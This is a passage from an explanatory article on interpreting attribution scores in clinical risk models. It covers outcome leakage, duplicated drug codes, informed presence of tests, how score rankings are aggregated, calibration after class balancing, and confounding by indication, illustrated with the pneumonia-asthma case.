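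- the patient received less than three days' supply of an oral corticosteroid;
- the patient had two or more outpatient visits with an asthma code.

Hospital or emergency care for asthma, or a longer course of corticosteroids, counted as an exacerbation. Of the 1,636 test patients who lost control, 1,397 (85%) had symptoms but no exacerbation.

Albuterol is one of the strongest inputs, and because it is a short-acting reliever, it can also count toward the outcome. Du and colleagues read its high score as a sign of unstable asthma, and heavy reliever use often is one. But a patient whose clinic renews her inhaler every two months also gets six prescriptions a year, whether or not she uses them. A model can predict her "loss of control" from her past prescriptions, because those tend to lead to future ones.

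This differs from the usual form of data leakage, in which a model receives information from after the date of prediction. Du and colleagues gave the model only events up to 1 January 2018 and took the outcomes from the following year. This separation keeps the outcomes out of the model's input, but a prescribing habit can continue from one year to the next.

Asthma diagnoses have the same overlap. Patients entered this task only if the same rules classed their asthma as controlled in the baseline year. They needed at least one asthma diagnosis to join the study, and two outpatient visits would have classed them as symptomatic, so each had exactly one such visit that year. A patient with one check-up in 2017 and two in 2018 is therefore counted as having lost control, even if she felt well throughout. Asthma codes from earlier years may score highly partly because they reflect how often a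 patient sees a doctor.

An analyst could test for this by counting how many patients met each rule, then ranking the codes again for an outcome based only on hospital and emergency visits. If albuterol still ranked as high, the case that it reflects worsening disease would be much stronger.

Sometimes a code records an early stage of the outcome. In *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained models on the diagnosis histories of 6.2 million Danish patients. Their best model had an ROC-AUC of 0.879 for cancer within three years. For histories that ended less than six months before the cancer diagnosis, the codes with the highest attribution scores included jaundice, abdominal pain, weight loss and tumours of the digestive organs. A patient with these codes may already have the cancer, and Placido and colleagues note that a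 code for a digestive tumour can be an indirect label for pancreatic cancer.

They responded by training other models without the codes from the last months before diagnosis. Removing twelve months lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.827. They also calculated scores separately by how long before diagnosis a history ended. Type 2 diabetes contributed more in histories that ended earlier. A single ranking for all patients would have mixed signs of a tumour that was already present with conditions recorded years before.

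### One drug under many codes

BERT-LER's vocabulary contains about 66,000 drug codes from two systems. RxNorm labels drugs by ingredient, strength and form, while the National Drug Code labels the products that pharmacies dispense. Albuterol inhalers appear under several codes in both systems, and Du and colleagues advise readers to interpret those codes' scores together.

If one patient's record contains three albuterol codes, they share the credit for what may be a single fact about her treatment. If three patients each have a different albuterol code, no patient's score is divided, but each code now looks rarer than the drug is. This matters because Du and colleagues reduce the scores of rare codes with the formula

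adjusted score = average score × max(0, 1 − k/n)

where n is the number of times the code occurs and k is a minimum frequency, which was 30 for the asthma ranking. Take a drug with an average score of 0.40 that occurs 120 times. Under one code, its adjusted score is 0.40 × (1 − 30/120) = 0.30. Under four codes that occur 30 times each, all four adjusted scores are zero. The drug disappears from the ranking even though the patients, their treatment and the model's outputs are the same.

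Attribution scores can also divide credit between a disease and its treatment. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* (Zheng, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later pancreatic cancer model developed with records from American veterans. The model identifies drugs by active ingredient, which avoids having multiple product codes for the same drug. Its three most predictive diagnoses were high blood pressure, diabetes and disorders of blood fats. Its top ten drugs included lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide, which lower blood pressure; simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol; and metformin and insulin, which treat diabetes.

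Diabetes therefore appears at least three times, once as a diagnosis and twice through its treatments. Zheng and colleagues think the drugs are probably markers of the underlying conditions rather than direct causes of the cancer. To find out how much the model relied on diabetes for a particular patient, a reader would have to add up the scores of all three entries, and even then might miss blood tests or complications that carry the same information.

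Some drugs affect the predicted result themselves, and a score cannot separate that effect from the effect of the disease they treat. In the anaemia task, hydroxyurea pushed the output strongly towards an abnormal result. Doctors prescribe it for sickle cell disease, which causes anaemia, but the drug can also cause anaemia by suppressing the bone marrow.

Researchers can reduce the splitting by grouping codes before training. *A deep learning model to dynamically predict cancer-associated thromboembolism* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined diagnosis codes into 1,862 broader categories, which also helped in applying the model in a second health system. But a group can contain unrelated conditions. One entry in Zheng and colleagues' top ten covers both glaucoma and congenital malformations of the eye, so its score cannot show which condition the model responded to.

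### Tests that someone had a reason to order

A laboratory result is in the record because someone ordered the test, usually for a reason. The entry therefore carries information regardless of its value, which is called informed presence. Du and colleagues point out that hospitals order some tests, such as osmolality, mainly for inpatients. A high score for such a test may therefore show that the patient was in hospital. They cite an observational study by Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) of the biases that healthcare processes introduce into records.

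Suppose the outcome rate is 10% among patients who never had a particular test, 28% among those with a normal result and 32% among those with an abnormal result. Compared with patients who never had the test, the log-odds of the outcome are 1.25 higher for those with a normal result and 1.44 higher for those with an abnormal one. If a model reproduces these rates and the reference input is an empty entry, about seven-eighths of the score for an abnormal result comes from having had the test at all. The hypothetical heart-failure patient's score of +0.41 for a natriuretic peptide test is ambiguous in the same way, because a reader can't tell from it whether her result was high.

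Comparing BERT-LER with and without test values gives a rough idea of how much the values matter. They matter a lot for anaemia, as expected, because an earlier red blood cell count is close to an earlier measurement of the outcome. Even so, the model reached a ROC-AUC of 0.787 for anaemia without any test values. For loss of asthma control, removing the values lowered the ROC-AUC by only 0.006, and the 95% confidence intervals almost coincide (0.665 to 0.698 with values, 0.660 to 0.692 without).

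The diagnosis-only model lacks drugs and procedures as well as tests, so its lower ROC-AUC could be due to the absence of any of them. A fairer measure of how much test orders contribute would use a comparison model with drugs and procedures but no test tokens.

*Quantifying surprise in clinical care* (Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues in which models given only demographic data, admission details and charges from the first day in hospital performed competitively with models given the full sequence of records. Charges mostly record what clinicians decided to do.

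The small effect of values in the asthma task also weakens physiological explanations of individual tests' scores. Du and colleagues fitted a line through each test's attribution scores to see whether they rose or fell with the result. Scores for worsening asthma fell as the kidneys' estimated filtration rate rose, and the researchers suggest that healthy kidneys reflect better general health. But the scores also fell as blood urea nitrogen rose, which doesn't fit this explanation because high urea nitrogen usually indicates poorer kidney function. Du and colleagues describe the laboratory findings as hypothesis-generating.

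Treatment decisions recorded in clinical notes can have high scores for similar reasons. In *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025) predicted whether ward patients would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The most influential terms from the notes included "nothing by mouth", chemotherapy and dialysis. Staff stop a patient from eating before a procedure, or when eating would be unsafe. The instruction is a sign that they already have a procedure planned or are concerned about the patient, and feeding the patient would not lower the risk.

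The model behind this list had an ROC-AUC of 0.860 in the validation hospital. A model that used structured data, such as vital signs and test results, but no notes reached 0.870. The high-scoring terms influenced the model that used them, but the structured data was evidently enough to predict about as well without them. Kotula and colleagues conclude that the terms did not meaningfully improve prediction, though they think such terms could still give clinicians useful context.

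### A disease that the protocol excluded

COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways most often caused by smoking, ranks high for loss of asthma control. Du and colleagues explain this by the overlap between the two diseases. However, their protocol excluded anyone with evidence of COPD before 1 January 2018, and the model received no events after that date. On a strict reading, almost no patient in the study should have had a COPD code in the model's input.

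The ranking includes only tokens that occur at least 30 times, so a few stray records are an unlikely explanation. The exclusion may have omitted some COPD codes in the model's vocabulary, or covered less than the five years of history available to the model. A rule based on earlier evidence might also have missed a diagnosis entered on 1 January itself. The paper does not resolve the discrepancy.

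The score would mean something different under each explanation. If the codes came from old records, the patients could be people whose doctors once suspected COPD and later settled on asthma. If the exclusion list was too short, the patients could have COPD and should not have been in the study. Someone with access to the data could check which explanation is right by listing the exact codes, their dates and the number of patients. The protocol rules out the medical explanation, but this is easy to miss because the explanation is reasonable in general.

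Du and colleagues connect the negative score for the 10–19 age group with research showing that adolescents have fewer exacerbations. But their study included only patients who were at least 18 on 1 January 2018. If the age token refers to that date, everyone in the group was 18 or 19.

### How patient scores become a ranking

Attribution methods score codes for one patient at a time, so ranking codes across patients requires combining the scores. The method used to combine them can change which code ranks first.

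A model that adds up evidence in log-odds might add 2.0 for a rare code, present in 2% of patients, and 0.3 for a common code, present in 60%. The rare code would multiply the odds by about 7.4 and the common code by about 1.35, so the rare code is much stronger evidence for any one patient who has it.

A usual summary for SHAP is the mean absolute score, with the average patient as the reference. If a code has weight w and a proportion p of patients have it, each patient with the code scores w(1 − p) and each patient without it scores −wp. The mean absolute score is

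p × w(1 − p) + (1 − p) × wp = 2wp(1 − p)

For the rare code, this is 2 × 2.0 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.078. For the common code, it is 2 × 0.3 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.144, so the weaker code ranks first.

Other methods give different results for the same two codes. The table assumes a sample of 1,000 patients, with each code appearing at most once per patient. Every row except the first uses an empty entry as the reference.

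| Method of combining scores | Rare code | Common code | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute score, average patient as reference | 0.078 | 0.144 | Common |
| Average among patients with the code | 2.0 | 0.3 | Rare |
| The same average, with a penalty for rare codes (k = 30) | 0 | 0.285 | Common |
| Total over all patients | 40 | 180 | Common |
| Total, multiplied by log(N/number of patients with the code) | 156 | 92 | Rare |
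| Total over 1,000 patients who all develop a rare outcome | 262 | 201 | Rare |

Du and colleagues use the penalty in the third row. This penalty keeps averages based on a few patients from distorting the ranking, but it also makes the order depend on sample size. With 4,000 patients, the rare code would occur 80 times and its adjusted score would be 1.25, well above the common code's 0.296.

Kotula and colleagues made the opposite adjustment. In a balanced sample of 5,000 patients, they added up each term's scores and multiplied the total by the logarithm in the fifth row, where N is the number of patients in the sample. The multiplier is large for rare terms and zero for a term that every patient has. It only partly offsets the advantage of common terms, because the total grows with the number of patients who have the term. If all scores were equal, the result would be highest for terms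 that appear in about 37% of patients, and a term in 1% of patients would get roughly the same result as one in 95%.

They also summed the scores across all the time points in a hospital stay, so a patient who stayed two weeks could influence the ranking far more than one who left after two days.

Placido and colleagues added up scores only for patients who developed pancreatic cancer, as in the last row of the table. This changes the order of the codes because those strongly linked to an outcome are more frequent among people who have it. In the example, the rare code appears in 13% of patients with the outcome, compared with 2% of everyone. They also used several partial histories from each patient, ending at different dates, which gives more influence to people with many entries.

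A code's score also depends on the records used to train the model. When Placido and colleagues trained a separate model on data from American veterans, its top codes overlapped only partly with those from the Danish model. Jaundice, diabetes and abdominal pain appeared in both. The veterans had much denser records, with a median of 188 diagnosis codes per patient compared with 22 in Denmark. The researchers also point to differences in referral, documentation and billing.

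These differences make it hard to compare rankings between papers. If albuterol ranks fifth in one study and twentieth in another, the reason could be its effect on the model's output, the number of codes for it, the sample size or the method of combining scores. A more informative table would give each code's frequency and its average score among patients who have it, so readers could see whether a high rank came from a strong effect or a large number of patients.

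### Attribution described as correlation

Two of these papers describe their scores as if the scores measured a relationship between a code and a disease. In their methods section, Placido et al. write that positive and negative scores indicate "positive and negative correlation with patients with pancreatic cancer". He et al., who predicted venous thromboembolism (VTE), or blood clots in the veins, in 80,808 people with cancer, write that scores reflect how far features "are correlated with patients who develop VTE".

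Measuring the correlation between a code and a disease requires knowing which patients have the code and which develop the disease. Integrated gradients use only the trained model, the patient's record and the reference input, so they give the same scores whether or not the patient later becomes ill. The totals in the Danish analysis included only patients who developed cancer, so the outcome did not vary and could not be correlated with anything.

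Training fits a model to observed outcomes, so the codes it relies on will often be correlated with those outcomes. But a code's score and its correlation with the outcome can have opposite signs. Suppose a model adds 1.0 to the log-odds for diabetes and subtracts 0.4 for metformin, which only people with diabetes take. Suppose also that it correctly predicts a risk of 1.8% without diabetes, 4.7% with untreated diabetes and 3.2% with diabetes and metformin.

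If one person in ten has diabetes and four-fifths of them take metformin, then 3.2% of metformin users develop the disease, compared with 1.9% of everyone else. Metformin is positively correlated with the disease because the people who take it have diabetes. Its attribution score against an empty entry is −0.4, because the model already counts diabetes separately. Someone who read the score as a correlation would wrongly conclude that the disease is less common among metformin users.

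Both papers contain data that directly answer the question about correlation. Placido and colleagues plot how often known risk factors occur in patients with and without cancer. The paper by He and colleagues lists lung cancer among the diagnoses with high importance in its model and gives the number of patients with each type of cancer who developed a clot. From those counts, 8.2% of patients with lung cancer had a clot within a year of starting treatment, compared with 5.4% of the other patients. The rate was higher for pancreatic cancer, at 12.7%, but about seven times as many patients had lung cancer, which would raise its position in any ranking based on totals.

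## Attribution scores and absolute risk

If the doctor of the hypothetical 67-year-old sees only the list of scores, without the 12% above it, she cannot work out how likely her patient is to go into hospital. The scores divide up the difference between the model's output for the patient and a reference output. This difference can be the same in two models for every patient, even though the models predict different risks for all of them.

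### Adding a constant to every prediction

Let f(x) be a model's output, in log-odds, for a record x. A second model adds the same constant c to the output for every record:

g(x) = f(x) + c

A Shapley value is an average of changes in v(S), the output when only the inputs in the set S are present. Adding c to every output also adds c to every v(S). This holds for both the interventional and the conditional version, because an average rises by c when every number in it does. The change from adding input i is therefore the same in both models:

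[v(S ∪ {i}) + c] − [v(S) + c] = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

Integrated gradients are also the same for f and g. The two functions differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient at every point on the path from the reference input to the record. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) uses the same cancellation in a proof about credit scores.

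The predicted risks, however, all change. Log-odds of z correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a patient with log-odds of −1.5 in the first model has a predicted risk of 18.2%. If c is −1, her log-odds in the second model are −2.5 and her predicted risk is 7.6%. A reference input with log-odds of −3 in the first model has log-odds of −4 in the second, so the patient's attribution scores add up to +1.5 in both.

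The model predicts a 12% risk for the hypothetical patient, but her absolute risk is 8%. Subtracting 0.45 from every patient's predicted log-odds would lower her prediction to 8%. Furosemide would still score +0.62 and diabetes +0.28, so the table does not show that the model overestimates her risk by half.

The ROC-AUC would not change either, so readers cannot check for this kind of error if a study reports only an ROC-AUC and attribution scores.

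Multiplying the log-odds does affect the scores. Developers often correct a model by replacing f(x) with a + b × f(x), estimating a and b from new patients. The intercept a cancels, as c did, but b multiplies every score. If b is 0.8, furosemide's +0.62 becomes +0.50. The correction doesn't change the order of the entries in a ranked list.

Some software reports scores in percentage points of probability instead of log-odds. The constant then no longer cancels. In the example with c = −1, the patient is 13.5 points above the reference in the first model and 5.8 points above it in the second. Even so, the scores alone do not determine the patient's absolute risk. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, gives the example of a patient with a predicted risk of 15% in a population that averages 10%. Age adds 2 points, blood pressure adds 4 and current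 medication subtracts 1. A patient with a predicted risk of 45% in a population that averages 40% could have the same three scores.

The guide also describes a patient whose scores add up to −0.1915, and reports this as a predicted risk about 36% lower than the average patient's. Calculating the 36% requires the average output as well as the scores. The two figures imply that the average output is about 53%, so the patient's predicted risk is about 34%.

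### From a score to a change in risk

A score in log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. For a score φ,

new odds = old odds × e^φ

A score of +1.5 multiplies the odds by about 4.5, but the change in risk depends on the starting point:

| Risk before | Risk after a score of +1.5 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 3.3 |
| 5% | 19.1% | 14.1 |
| 30% | 65.8% | 35.8 |
| 50% | 81.8% | 31.8 |
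| 90% | 97.6% | 7.6 |

In the first row the risk more than quadruples, but only about 3 more patients in every 100 have the outcome. In the third row the risk roughly doubles, and about 36 more patients in every 100 have it.

For the same reason, a single entry's score has more than one correct value in percentage points. Suppose the hypothetical patient's model simply adds up its entries in log-odds and the reference output is 4%. If the diabetes score of +0.28 comes first, it raises the predicted risk by 1.2 points, from 4% to 5.2%. If it comes last, it raises the predicted risk by 2.7 points, from 9.3% to 12%.

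A reader also has to know which scale the scores are on. Du and colleagues define the scores for their asthma model, BERT-LER, in terms of the model's "prediction function", but do not specify whether its output is a probability or log-odds. A score of +0.3 would add 30 percentage points to the predicted risk if the output is a probability, but would multiply the predicted odds by 1.35 if it is log-odds.

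### What the reference output adds

If the software also displays the reference output, the doctor can calculate the predicted risk. A reference output of 4% corresponds to log-odds of −3.18. The four scores in the hypothetical patient's table add up to +1.19. If the scores of all her other entries add up to zero, her log-odds are −3.18 + 1.19 = −1.99, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 12%.

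This only reproduces the model's prediction. If the model is also well calibrated in a setting like hers, about 12 of every 100 patients with this prediction will go into hospital within a year. Calibration does not show that diabetes causes any particular share of that risk.

The reference output is not necessarily anyone's risk. BERT-LER's reference, a mix of zero vectors and average embeddings, does not represent a patient, so the model's output for it cannot be checked against the outcomes of any group of people.

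Sudjianto and Burakov's work helps to explain why the starting point matters. They study weight of evidence, a measure of how far a person's record should move an estimate away from the overall outcome rate. For a record x and an overall rate π, it is

W(x) = log-odds of the outcome given x − log-odds of π

By Bayes' rule, W(x) is also the logarithm of the ratio of the record's frequency among people with the outcome to its frequency among people without it. Doctors use the same kind of ratio to interpret a diagnostic test, but they also need to know how common the disease is to turn a test result into a probability.

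A record that raises the risk from 4% to 12% is about 3.3 times as common among patients who have the outcome as among those who don't. If that ratio were the same in other populations, patients with that record would have a risk of 3.2% where the overall rate is 1%, and 45% where it is 20%.

Sudjianto and Burakov prove that Shapley values divide this evidence exactly under three conditions. The model's probabilities must be correct, and the calculation must fill in missing inputs from people who match on the known ones. The calculation must also average probabilities before converting them to log-odds. Many SHAP analyses don't meet this third condition because they average log-odds directly.

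Converting the average log-odds to a risk can also give a different result from averaging the predicted risks, which affects how a reader should interpret the starting value. Suppose that half of a population has log-odds of −5 and the other half −2, so the predicted risks are 0.7% and 11.9%. The average predicted risk is 6.3%, but the average log-odds is −3.5, which converts to a risk of 2.9%. A doctor who converted a SHAP starting value of −3.5 and took the result for the population's average risk would underestimate that average by more than half.

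### Choosing whom to compare the patient with

A patient with a 12% risk is 8 percentage points above a population average of 4%, but 3 points below the 15% average for people her age. If those averages are the reference outputs, her log-odds scores add up to +1.19 relative to the population and −0.26 relative to her age group. The first total helps to explain why she is at higher risk than most adults, and the second why she is at lower risk than most people her age. A clinic deciding whom to screen might want the comparison with the population, while a woman asking whether she is doing well for her age wants the comparison with her age group.

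Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context* that medical researchers should choose the reference to suit the clinical question. They illustrate how the reference affects the scores with a model that adds a cholesterol measure and a blood sugar measure, weighted equally. The cholesterol measure averages 0.5 in the population and the blood sugar measure averages 1.5, so a patient with zero on both gets scores of −0.5 for cholesterol and −1.5 for blood sugar. The scores differ only because the patient's blood sugar is further from the average. In a population whose cholesterol measure averaged −0.5, the same patient's cholesterol score would be +0.5.

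A badly chosen reference can also hide the model's use of an input. In another of their examples, the output is 1 only for men who are eligible for surgery, so the model never recommends surgery for a woman. If all the reference patients are men, sex gets an interventional score of zero, because replacing one man's sex with another's changes nothing. Someone checking the model for fairness at a hospital that treats only men could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use sex.

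Ter-Minassian and colleagues recommend different versions of the Shapley value for different uses. They consider the interventional version useful for checking how a model would respond if a patient's sex were different, though a score of zero does not rule out a problem with the model. To justify a clinical decision, they prefer versions that use knowledge of cause and effect, but warn that these can mislead if the assumed causes are wrong. Their constructed examples prove that the reference can change an explanation, but do not show how often this would mislead a clinician.

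*The Statistical Compass* (2026) similarly concludes that a feature's importance does not depend only on the model. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns that the "average" patient may not represent typical clinical cases. For example, an average patient may be 52% female.

Sudjianto and Burakov show that changing the reference group can change which input ranks highest. In their simulation, a loan applicant had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53% of the available credit. When they compared the applicant with a broad group of applicants who had narrowly passed, the missed payment contributed most to the poor score. When they instead used people who had passed despite payment histories more like the applicant's, and who used 27% of their credit on average, credit use contributed most. Similarly, if a patient with diabetes were compared with other people who have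 diabetes rather than with the general population, the diagnosis would account for little or nothing.

In the supplement to their study, which used SHAP to select predictors of falls in Scottish patients, Yan and colleagues use "absolute risk prediction" for the risk the model predicts for a patient. They use "baseline risk prediction" for the difference between that risk and the predicted risk for a reference person, such as an average healthy patient. Attribution scores divide only this difference among the predictors.

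Their comparison of age groups shows why the distinction matters. They calculated scores separately for low-risk patients under and over 65, with a new reference for each group. They selected only patients whose predicted risk was very close to that of the average patient in that age group who had no recorded fall. If that average patient was also the reference, each selected patient's scores must add up to almost zero in both groups, even though age is one of the strongest predictors of falls. A reader could not tell from the totals which group was at higher risk.

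In the same analysis, atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, generally lowered the predicted risk of younger patients and raised that of older ones. Yan and colleagues interpret this as an interaction with age. Recalculating both sets of scores against the same reference would show how much of the difference between the age groups depends on the choice of reference.

### Models trained on balanced data

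Many clinical outcomes are rare, so developers sometimes train a model on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome. They usually do this to stop the model from labelling almost everyone as low-risk. To balance the numbers, they may discard records of patients without the outcome, duplicate records of patients with it, or create artificial records of patients with it.

Balancing the data changes the meaning of the output. If 10% of patients have the outcome, there are nine patients without it for each patient with it, so balancing gives each patient with the outcome nine times the weight of each patient without it. A model that fits the balanced data perfectly will give every patient nine times the true odds, which adds 2.2, the constant c from the proof, to everyone's log-odds. The attribution scores stay the same if the reference patients do, but every predicted risk is too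 high.

If the only distortion is this constant, the correction for an outcome rate of π is

corrected odds = output odds × π/(1 − π)

Du and colleagues trained BERT-LER with equal representation of each class, but 40.7% of patients in the training cohort lost asthma control. They show the record of a hypothetical patient with an output of 0.60 for loss of control, and describe this output as a 60% probability. An output of 0.60 corresponds to odds of 1.5. Adjusting these odds to the cohort's rate gives 1.5 × 0.407/0.593, or about 1.03, which is a risk of 51%.

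The correction is much larger for the paper's other binary asthma task, which predicts exacerbations, because only 9.8% of patients in that training cohort had one. The same output of 0.60 would mean a risk of about 14%.

These corrected figures are illustrative calculations and do not come from Du and colleagues. They assume that BERT-LER's outputs are calibrated to a population in which half the patients have the outcome, which Du and colleagues did not test. They evaluated the asthma models with ROC-AUC and a second measure that also depends only on how patients are ranked, and they used ROC-AUC to decide when to stop training for the two-way tasks. The true risk for an output of 0.60 could therefore be higher or lower than 51%.

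Other studies support the direction of the correction. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that balancing the data for logistic regression did not improve ROC-AUC and led to strong overestimates of risk, especially when the outcome was rare. In the paper's example, if a model overestimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, doctors may refer the patient for specialised surgery too readily.

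*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested three balancing methods on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. Outcome rates ranged from 1.85% for low blood sugar in intensive care to 35% for diabetes in a group of Pima women. The researchers balanced only the training data and evaluated the models on patients with the original outcome rates. None of the methods improved discrimination, and the average changes in ROC-AUC ranged from −0.002 to −0.01. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

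At the lowest of those outcome rates, an output of 0.60 from a perfectly balanced model would correspond to a risk below 3%.

Correcting for the outcome rate may not be enough. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that balancing also damaged the calibration slope, so the error was not just a constant. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations in which standard recalibration did not fully repair the predictions. They also note that developers who want to detect more cases can often lower the decision threshold of a well-calibrated model instead of balancing the data.

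Recalibration can still bring a model's predictions closer to the observed rates. *Leveraging machine learning models to forecast pediatric allergic rhinitis exacerbation risk* describes a logistic model whose raw outputs were mildly miscalibrated after training gave extra weight to the rarer class. Platt scaling, which fits a new intercept and slope, reduced the miscalibration. But if a hospital displayed the recalibrated risk beside scores from the original model, the scores would no longer add up to the displayed prediction. The software would need to rescale them and use the new reference output.

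### Faithful scores and calibrated risks

Faithfulness, or how accurately the scores describe the model, is separate from calibration, so a study can achieve either one without the other.

One example covers all four combinations. It adapts a case from Ter-Minassian and colleagues in which a model uses a patient's sex but ignores whether the patient is eligible for surgery. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients are men, and that 30% of the men and 10% of the women have an operation within a year. A calibrated model that uses only sex predicts those rates. Because 20% of all patients have the operation, training on balanced data multiplies the predicted odds by four, which raises the predictions to 63% for men and 31% for women.

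Suppose also that 80% of the men and 40% of the women are eligible. For an eligible man, the log-odds scores against the hospital's average patient are:

| Type of score | Calibrated model, predicts 30% | Balanced model, predicts 63% |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | Sex +0.67, eligibility 0 | Sex +0.67, eligibility 0 |
| Conditional | Sex +0.56, eligibility +0.11 | Sex +0.56, eligibility +0.11 |

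The interventional scores are faithful to both models, because they give no credit to eligibility, which neither model uses. The conditional scores misrepresent what the models use, because they credit eligibility for its correlation with sex. Both results hold equally for the calibrated model, whose prediction is right, and the balanced model, whose prediction is more than twice the true rate.

The columns match only because both sets of scores use the hospital's patients as the reference. About 59% of the balanced training set would be men. An analyst who used that set as the reference would get an interventional score of +0.55 for sex instead of +0.67 for the same model and patient.

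Yan and colleagues' simpler models show that attribution scores can be faithful whether calibration is good or poor. These are Cox models, which predict the time until an event. Each term's contribution can be read exactly from its coefficient. Their baseline model for falls had a calibration slope of 1.063 and an intercept of −0.006, close to the ideal values of 1 and 0. For a model of disease progression or death in people with HIV, they used attribution scores to choose extra terms. The C-index, which measures ranking, rose from 0.725 to 0.770, but the calibration slope went from 1.156 to 1.650 and the intercept from −0.196 to −0.656. Yan and colleagues describe the calibration as similar, but both values moved further from the ideal.

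Du and colleagues report no calibration results for BERT-LER. They describe their check of its attribution scores as qualitative and leave a formal test of faithfulness to future work. The high-ranking asthma codes are plausible to clinicians, but the scores could still inaccurately reflect how the model works, and the predicted risk of 0.60 could be wrong.

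## Influence on a prediction and causes of disease

Even if the hypothetical heart-failure model were well calibrated and its attribution scores were faithful, the doctor could not tell from furosemide's score of +0.62 whether her patient would be safer without the drug.

### Setting a factor and setting an input

Let A be a treatment, which a patient either takes (1) or does not take (0), and let x be the rest of her record. For patients with record x, the causal effect of A is

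risk if A were set to 1 − risk if A were set to 0

The corresponding change in the model's output is

f(1, x) − f(0, x)

An analyst can quickly calculate the second difference by editing the record, but nobody can observe the first in a single patient, because she either takes the treatment or does not.

If a model fits its data well, f(1, x) is close to the outcome rate among patients with record x who took the treatment, and f(0, x) is close to the rate among those who did not. The difference between these rates equals the causal effect only if the two groups would have had the same risk under the same treatment. This is unusual outside a randomised trial, because doctors choose whom to treat.

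### Confounding by indication

Confounding by indication occurs when a treatment appears linked to bad outcomes because sicker patients are more likely to receive it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half have severe disease and half have mild disease. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome from 40% to 30% in severe disease and from 10% to 5% in mild disease.

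| Group | Patients | Risk | Patients with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 30% | 120 |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 10% | 40 |

Of the 500 treated patients, 125 have the outcome, or 25%. Of the 500 untreated patients, 80 do, or 16%.

If the record does not include severity, an accurate model predicts a 25% risk for treated patients and a 16% risk for untreated ones. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its score for treatment is +0.56 in log-odds relative to no treatment. But if doctors treated all 1,000 patients, 17.5% would have the outcome, and if they treated nobody, 25% would. Treatment therefore lowers the average risk by 7.5 percentage points, but adding it to a patient's record raises the model's prediction by 9 points.

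Recording severity would help. With severity as a second input, the treatment changes the output by −0.44 in severe disease and −0.75 in mild disease. A larger dataset without severity would not help, because the rates would stay the same.

If only some severe patients have their severity recorded, the treatment's score can still have the wrong sign. Suppose that 60% of severe patients, treated or not, have a code for severe disease, and no mild patients do. Among patients without the code, the risk is 20.4% with treatment and 12.7% without it. The treatment's score would then have the right sign for patients with the code but the wrong sign for everyone else.

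*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PREDICT, a model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. PREDICT estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and its inputs include whether the person takes medication to lower blood pressure. The model predicts a 15% risk for a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes the medication and has a systolic pressure of 120. It predicts 11% if the medication input is changed to "no". The paper suggests that the medication stands in for an earlier diagnosis of hypertension, which the model does not include. Stopping the medication would not remove that history, and her blood pressure would probably rise.

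### The pneumonia model and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of this problem. In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat those at low risk as outpatients.

Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an ROC-AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a less accurate system that produced rules people could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

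The researchers took the rule to the project's doctors. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real, because hospitals probably admitted most of these patients at once. Caruana and colleagues add that such patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that a smaller share of them died than in the general population. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) gives another reason, that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

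The 2015 paper presents the effect of intensive care as a fact but gives no figures on how hospitals treated patients with asthma, so the explanation rests on the doctors' judgement. This explanation is much more credible than the idea that asthma protects people from pneumonia, but the model's output was compatible with both.

The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but they could see the weight and change it by hand.

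Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which adds up a separate curve for each input and terms for a few pairs of inputs. Anyone can read an input's contribution directly from its curve, so the explanation is exact. The model's ROC-AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not recognised as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

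A faithful explanation was valuable here because it exposed a dangerous pattern. A hospital that relied on the predictions to decide whom to send home could have withdrawn the care that kept patients with asthma alive. But the explanation did not include the reason for the pattern, which came from doctors who knew how hospitals treated asthma. The pattern also attracted attention because it was surprising, and a confounded pattern that agreed with medical opinion could have passed the same review.

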